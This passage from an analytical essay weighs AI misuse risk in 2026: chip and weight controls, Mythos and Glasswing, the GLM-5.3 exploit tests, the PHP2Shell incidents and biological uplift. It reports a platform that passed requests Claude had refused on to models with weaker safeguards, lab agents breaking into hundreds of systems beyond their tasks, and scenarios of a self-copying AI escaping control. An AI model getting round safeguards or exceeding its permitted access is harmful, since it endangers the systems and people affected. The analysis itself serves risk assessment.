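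Amodei wants outside evaluators with nearly the same access as employees, and a government able to block models that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports both but expects disputes over which models to block, because methods of assessing risk are still poor. To control the pace of AI development, Amodei would block models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, while Lifland would rather cap the compute companies use for AI research and development. thezvi doubts that audits will constrain a company that wants to get around them.

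### Whom the measures delay

| Measure | Effect on a rival state's leading companies | Effect on a small malicious group |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on buying and renting chips | Probably a delay of months | Almost no direct effect, since it needs few chips |
| Security for weights | A delay only if the company can stop state spies | Prevents theft at about RAND's level 3 |
| Customer checks and staged release | Little, apart from leaving less to copy | A delay until an equally capable open-weight model appears |
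| Action against distillation | Probably a delay of weeks or months | None directly |
| A waiting period required by American law | Little, and the companies catch up | A delay of months for capabilities that do not yet exist |
| A six-week training delay at one company | Almost none | Almost none |

No measure in the table affects a group that has already downloaded a capable enough model. The training delay is the weakest measure against future models, though it may be worth having if it leads to better security for the weights.

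Chip controls and action against distillation can still delay small groups indirectly, by slowing the Chinese companies that publish most of the widely used open-weight models. A terrorist who cannot train a model has to wait for somebody to publish one, so a six-month delay to Moonshot's next flagship would also delay anyone relying on its release. The benefit would disappear if an American or European company published an equally good model in the meantime. It would be much larger if scarce chips led Chinese companies to stop publishing their best weights.

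## Whether defenders keep pace: the evidence from hacking and biology

Controls on chips, weights and accounts mostly delay the spread of AI by months, and the delay helps little unless defenders use it. Hacking provided a partial test in 2026, when Anthropic held back a dangerous model so that defenders could work with it first. About five months later, a Chinese company published the weights of a model with similar skills. Biology has had no such test, so the evidence about it is less direct.

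### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

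Anthropic gave access to the model to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, but not to the public, so that they could repair software that many others depend on (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). It also offered up to $100 million of free use. By June these partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and about 150 more organisations were joining, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

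Mozilla's work on its Firefox browser shows how much faster a well-organised defender could work. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Browser makers had long considered it unrealistic to remove every exploitable flaw, and had tried instead to make attacks very expensive. Mozilla now believes that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively", according to *The zero-days are numbered* (2026).

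Others worried about what would happen when criminals got the same ability. Anthropic warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who defends open models, later collected similar warnings in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states, and thezvi had predicted chaos. None of these warnings specified how many attacks or how much damage to expect, so it is hard to say whether later events proved them wrong.

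### An open-weight model with similar skills

By the summer, many security specialists thought restricted access could not last. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interpreted a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as meaning that governments could no longer limit such abilities to people with good intentions.

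At that time, open-weight models were good at finding some flaws but much worse at turning them into working attacks. Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep told SC Media in July that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at building such attacks. Anthropic had said it expected many other companies to have models comparable to Mythos within six to 12 months.

One arrived sooner, when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August. Anthropic then compared it with Mythos Preview on known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 produced a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). This is only one test, and GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's broader hacking index. But it was the first open-weight model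 that could plausibly test April's warnings, and Lambert treats it as the one that crossed the threshold.

In April, Lambert had called the alarm over Mythos misguided. Shortly before the October disclosures, he wrote that little seemed to have changed in the month or so since Z.ai published the weights. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought there would have been more attacks, but that existing trends would have accelerated rather than reached a new level of danger.

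The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because by the time GLM-5.3 arrived in late August, defenders had spent almost five months repairing flaws with Mythos's help. A criminal who had obtained Mythos in April could have used the flaws that Mozilla and the other partners were still finding. One would therefore expect a quiet September if Lambert was right about the danger, but also if the delay worked. The quiet does count against the idea that any public release of such a model would immediately cause a disaster.

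### The disclosures of October 2026

On 21 October the PHP Foundation announced two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70 per cent of websites use. The flaws, called PHP2Shell, could let an attacker take control of a server. The same day, GitLab, a platform for writing software, released a fix for a flaw of the highest possible severity. According to Sundararajan's *Black October*, security specialists gave the month that name because so many incidents came together.

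Defenders found the PHP flaws without open-weight models. The security company Calif found them first, using OpenAI's models and its own experts, and had built working attacks by early August. OpenAI and Wiz, Google's security company, later found them independently. Researchers had noticed some of the underlying problems in 2024 but had judged them too complex to exploit, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. Such judgements are no longer safe, because they depend on an attacker's patience and skill, and AI can now substitute for both.

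The repair went less well than the discovery. Someone leaked details of the attack before the fix was ready. Volunteers did much of the work on the fix, which at first did not cover older versions of PHP. Reports of what followed are easy to misread, because finding a flaw, attempting an attack and causing damage are three different things.

| What people count | PHP2Shell in October 2026 | What the figure leaves out |
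|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | Two critical flaws, with at least one in every PHP version released in the past decade | Whether anyone used them |
| Attacks attempted | Thousands in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes and later millions | Whether they worked, since one person's program can make thousands of attempts |
| Harm done | No successful attacks that the PHP Foundation knew of, though Amazon said attackers were exploiting the flaw broadly | Break-ins that nobody has noticed or reported |

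The counts of attempts come from Matthew Prince, quoted in Hindustan Times' *The internet is under attack, and we have very few answers*. Prince heads Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites. Cloudflare had begun to block the attack about nine hours before the public announcement, including for customers who pay nothing. This protected many small sites whose owners had not yet heard of the flaw. The British government took 32 services offline, largely as a precaution. That did real harm, though much less than a successful attack on them would have done.

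In more serious incidents that month, hackers used AI agents to attack 16 banks and investment companies in South Korea, and thieves may have stolen billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Lambert considers the Binance case a poor indicator, because criminals were robbing such exchanges long before they had capable AI. The Korean attack is evidence that criminals use AI, but not that they needed open weights to do it.

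Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* points out that a rise in the number of flaws need not bring an equal rise in attacks. In Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026), Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, says attackers have historically exploited 5 or 6 per cent of known flaws, and he sees no sign that this share is growing. But if the share stays the same and researchers publish three times as many flaws, attackers will exploit three times as many.

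Attackers have also become much faster. According to Daniel, it used to take a month or two for someone to demonstrate an attack on a newly published flaw, and another month or two for criminals to get a ready-made tool. Each step now takes hours or days. A company that installed every update within 30 days would once have finished before most criminals could attack. If criminals now need only two days, the same company is exposed for up to four weeks.

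After the October disclosures, Lambert partly retreated. He still largely stands by what he wrote but is nervous about it, and he says he is not a cybersecurity expert. He now thinks "fine" may be the wrong word for a period when every software company has to change how it works, at great expense. He also gives more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted instability rather than catastrophe. He still disagrees with those who expected public infrastructure to collapse, which had not happened by the end of October.

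Several industry leaders were more pessimistic. UNN's *Cybersecurity experts sound the alarm over a new era of AI-powered hacking* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman no longer believed people could fix every bug, and that Jason Clinton, a security chief at Anthropic, expected there would be too little time to repair critical infrastructure. Both men work for companies that sell AI to defenders, but they also see more than Lambert does of what unreleased models can do.

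### From a published fix to an attack

A fix can help attackers, because it shows them which part of the program was faulty. Open-source developers often publish a fix some time before users receive it in an update. Epoch AI tested whether an open-weight model could use this gap, and reported the results on 29 October.

Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox and the public code changes that Mozilla had made since releasing it. The model had to work out on its own which changes fixed security flaws, then build an attack on people still using the earlier version. It succeeded against all six releases tested, for roughly $1,000 each. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian account of the study, adds that the releases dated from 17 September to 26 October and that each attack took between 12 and 48 hours to develop. Anyone using one of these releases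 who visited a malicious web page could have lost files from their computer.

The six successful attacks are not fully independent evidence, because each also relied on the same further unpublished flaw, which the model rediscovered every time. Epoch AI reported this flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the 27 October update. The same method might therefore fail against later versions until someone finds a replacement for the flaw. It failed against Chrome, although the researchers spent about $100,000. They warn that a better model might succeed.

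Closed models have similar skills. In its own study, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes, and from 8 of 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. Keeping code secret therefore offers limited protection. Epoch AI added evidence that someone could build working attacks from fixes with a model that no company can switch off, for about the price of a laptop.

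Lambert replies that a working attack is only one step towards doing harm, because a criminal still has to get people to visit the page, avoid detection and use the stolen files. This is true, but criminals have done those things for decades, while building the attack used to require rare expertise.

The study implies that finding flaws faster can backfire on defenders if fixes don't also reach users faster. Each of the 10,000 flaws that Glasswing's partners found needs a repair, and each repair may show attackers how to target users who have not installed it. Epoch AI advises developers to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them, and to avoid publishing several fixes at the same time if an attacker could combine the flaws they repair.

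Organisations that use the software have to change as well. Large companies usually test an update before installing it, because a bad update can break their systems. Daniel thinks waiting is now too risky. He compares a 1 per cent chance of breaking something with the risk of an attack that costs $50 million. If a bad update would cause $5 million of damage, for instance, installing it at once would cost $50,000 on average, while even a 0.2 per cent chance of the attack would cost $100,000. But this calculation is harder for a hospital, where a broken system can also endanger patients.

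### What AI has contributed to biological attacks

No known terrorist has used AI to cause mass deaths with a biological weapon. Companies therefore rely on uplift trials, which compare the plans people make with and without an AI's help. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, people who used Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as those who did not. Anthropic considered the risk acceptable but could not rule out that the model needed stronger safeguards, so it switched them on as a precaution. Meta had found no significant benefit from its older Llama 3 model, whether or not people had formal training.

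Together, the trials suggest that newer models help novices more. Both models are old by late-2026 standards, so today's best models could probably help even more. But the trials scored plans and did not measure whether a novice could carry one out in a laboratory, where much of the difficulty lies.

In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. They were working scientists, and the company could not say that they intended harm, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* adds that a search of 30 days of activity found about 35 research efforts of possible concern. Many such projects have legitimate uses, since scientists study how a virus could become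 more dangerous partly to recognise the change when it happens naturally.

The disclosure therefore provides little evidence about novices. It provides better evidence about skilled people in established institutions, who are harder to classify as irresponsible. One case involved a grant application for research that could make a virus spread more easily, in a project linked to a military research institute. Claude's safeguards blocked the request, but the scientists had reached Claude through another company's platform, which automatically passed refused requests to AI models with weaker safeguards. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, reports that the platform's operator regained access under new identities after Anthropic closed the accounts.

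Safeguards did limit what some users could get. In another case, they kept a researcher from using Anthropic's most capable models, and the researcher used weaker ones for several weeks. Nearly all the misuse in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) involved models below the Fable and Mythos class. Anthropic could discover this misuse only because it went through the company's own computers, so the number of known cases is a poor guide to the total.

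Terrorists' record is somewhat reassuring. After the attacks of 2001, American officials feared terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, but over the next two decades terrorists managed only crude weapons that killed few people, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future*. *Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats* argues that terrorists generally prefer cheap, reliable tools to sophisticated ones.

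However, AI has itself become a cheap and reliable tool. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* draws on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, who described using leading AI models to learn from failed attacks and improve their weapons. These uses did not involve biology or reach the scale that AI safety researchers fear, but they show that a violent group with modest resources can use AI routinely.

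### The physical steps

A biological attacker needs the materials, equipment and skill that Kapoor and Narayanan mention, and must also produce enough of the pathogen and deliver it. An AI's instructions can make some of these steps easier but do not remove any. Suppose an attack requires four steps and a novice has a 20 per cent chance of completing each, which gives a 0.16 per cent chance of completing all four. If AI doubles the chance of success at two steps that depend mainly on knowledge, the overall chance rises to 0.64 per cent. Governments could bring it back to 0.16 per cent by halving the chance of success at the other two, for example with stricter checks on orders of DNA and equipment.

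If AI doubled the chance at all four steps, the total would be 2.6 per cent, which is 16 times the original risk. This is why it matters so much that a capable model may be able to look at a novice's failed experiment and suggest what went wrong, which a textbook cannot do. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites a warning from the Center for a New American Security that such help could bring biological weapons within reach of more groups. The paper also says that the actual effect could be lower than it estimates or significantly higher, particularly for biological terrorism.

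### Predictions that events could check

April's warnings about Mythos were too vague to test properly. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026), an October paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, ends with nine predictions about how the first major terrorist attack with AI may happen. The researchers worded these so that events could prove them wrong.

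They count an attack as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Stephen Casper explained that the group thinks the attack will probably involve hacking, biology or chemistry. They also think it will probably depend on an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards, because a company that uses all the best protections can make its model very difficult to misuse. Casper thinks the risk is credible within months or a year or two, if not already.

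If the first attack involved a closed model with excellent safeguards, this account would be wrong, and so would much of the case for concentrating on open weights. Investigators would have to identify the attackers' model to check this, which may be impossible if it ran on a private computer. Governments could improve the chances of identifying it by deciding in advance who will investigate and what evidence companies must keep.

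Casper also made a nearer-term forecast. He expects an open-weight model to match the hacking skills of Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026, because open-weight models have stayed about six months behind. Testers could settle this by giving both kinds of model the same tasks. A match would increase the danger, but it would not mean that an attack had happened.

The definition excludes some of the most relevant events. A theft of billions from Binance would exceed the financial threshold but would not count as terrorism, and neither would an accident at an AI company, however many people it harmed. The predictions therefore cover malicious users but not disasters caused by careless developers.

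### Why defence may work better in hacking than in biology

A software company can fix a flaw once and send the fix to millions of computers within days. It can also search its program for flaws before release, which an outside attacker cannot do. Daniel hopes companies will use AI for this, so that new software ships with fewer flaws. Jake Williams of the security firm Hunter Strategy expects more old flaws to surface but thinks the supply of easy ones is limited. If both are right, the present wave could be the worst part of a transition that leaves defenders better off.

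Defense is slower in biology than in hacking. Amodei estimates that defending a population takes years even in the best case. There is also no fixed set of new pathogens that defenders can gradually work through.

Attackers also move more slowly in biology, where they may wait weeks for the result of an experiment and risk infecting themselves. Attempts will be much rarer, but defenders will learn less from them. The millions of attempts against PHP gave companies information within hours, while the first useful information about a biological attack might come from sick people. A single successful attack could also kill far more people than the failure of a website.

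Because of this difference, a quiet period is more reassuring in hacking than in biology. If criminals have had a capable hacking model for a year and caused little extra damage, that is fairly good evidence that defenders are keeping pace, because thousands of criminals will have tried it. A year without a biological attack is weak evidence, since it may be that nobody tried. Alexander expects governments to act after a small first disaster, but the first biological disaster may not be small.

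Good defences in one field also cannot compensate for bad ones in another, because a group that wants to kill as many people as possible can choose the weapon its victims are least prepared for. If governments spent everything they had on computer security after October 2026, they might make biology more attractive to such a group.

### AI that acts and improves on its own

The April warnings were about AI as a tool. Most attackers in 2026 were people who used AI for something they already wanted to do, and they still had to choose a target and profit from the result. An irresponsible developer of transformative AI might have a system that chooses its own steps, copies itself to other computers and works on improving its abilities. The record of GLM-5.3 gives little information about how defenders would cope with such a system.

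The closest evidence comes from accidents at leading companies. The Harvard Gazette reports that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into hundreds of company and government systems in the United States and Australia during 2026. Careless developers therefore already have AI that attacks other people without being told to. However, these agents were mostly trying to finish a task, and the companies could stop them. Handling such agents well does not show that defenders could handle one that hides and plans against them.

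Defenders in 2026 also had the better models. Mozilla could use Mythos months before criminals had anything similar, and was fixing flaws that attackers would later look for with a less capable model. Defenders have this advantage only if the dangerous AI comes from a developer who is behind. If the irresponsible developer is one of the leaders, or catches up during a fast takeoff, nobody will have had a stronger model to prepare with.

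An AI that improves itself could also overtake defences that are adequate now. Suppose defenders can repair 1,000 serious flaws a month while an attacking AI finds 500. If the AI's rate doubles every four months, it will find 1,000 a month after four months and 2,000 after eight, twice as many as defenders can repair. Defenders could use AI to speed up their own work, but hospitals and water companies would still have to install the repairs. An AI able to do most research might also use methods of attack that nobody has begun to prepare for, so governments that judge their readiness by success against today's hackers could overestimate it.

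Some of the preparation would still help against an escaped AI. The AI would have more trouble getting money or computing power if banks and data centres had repaired their software, and a laboratory that checks its customers would refuse a dangerous order whether a person or an AI had placed it. Such defences make particular routes harder, but neither the hacking of 2026 nor the absence of a biological attack shows whether they could stop a system that can look for new routes faster than people can close them.
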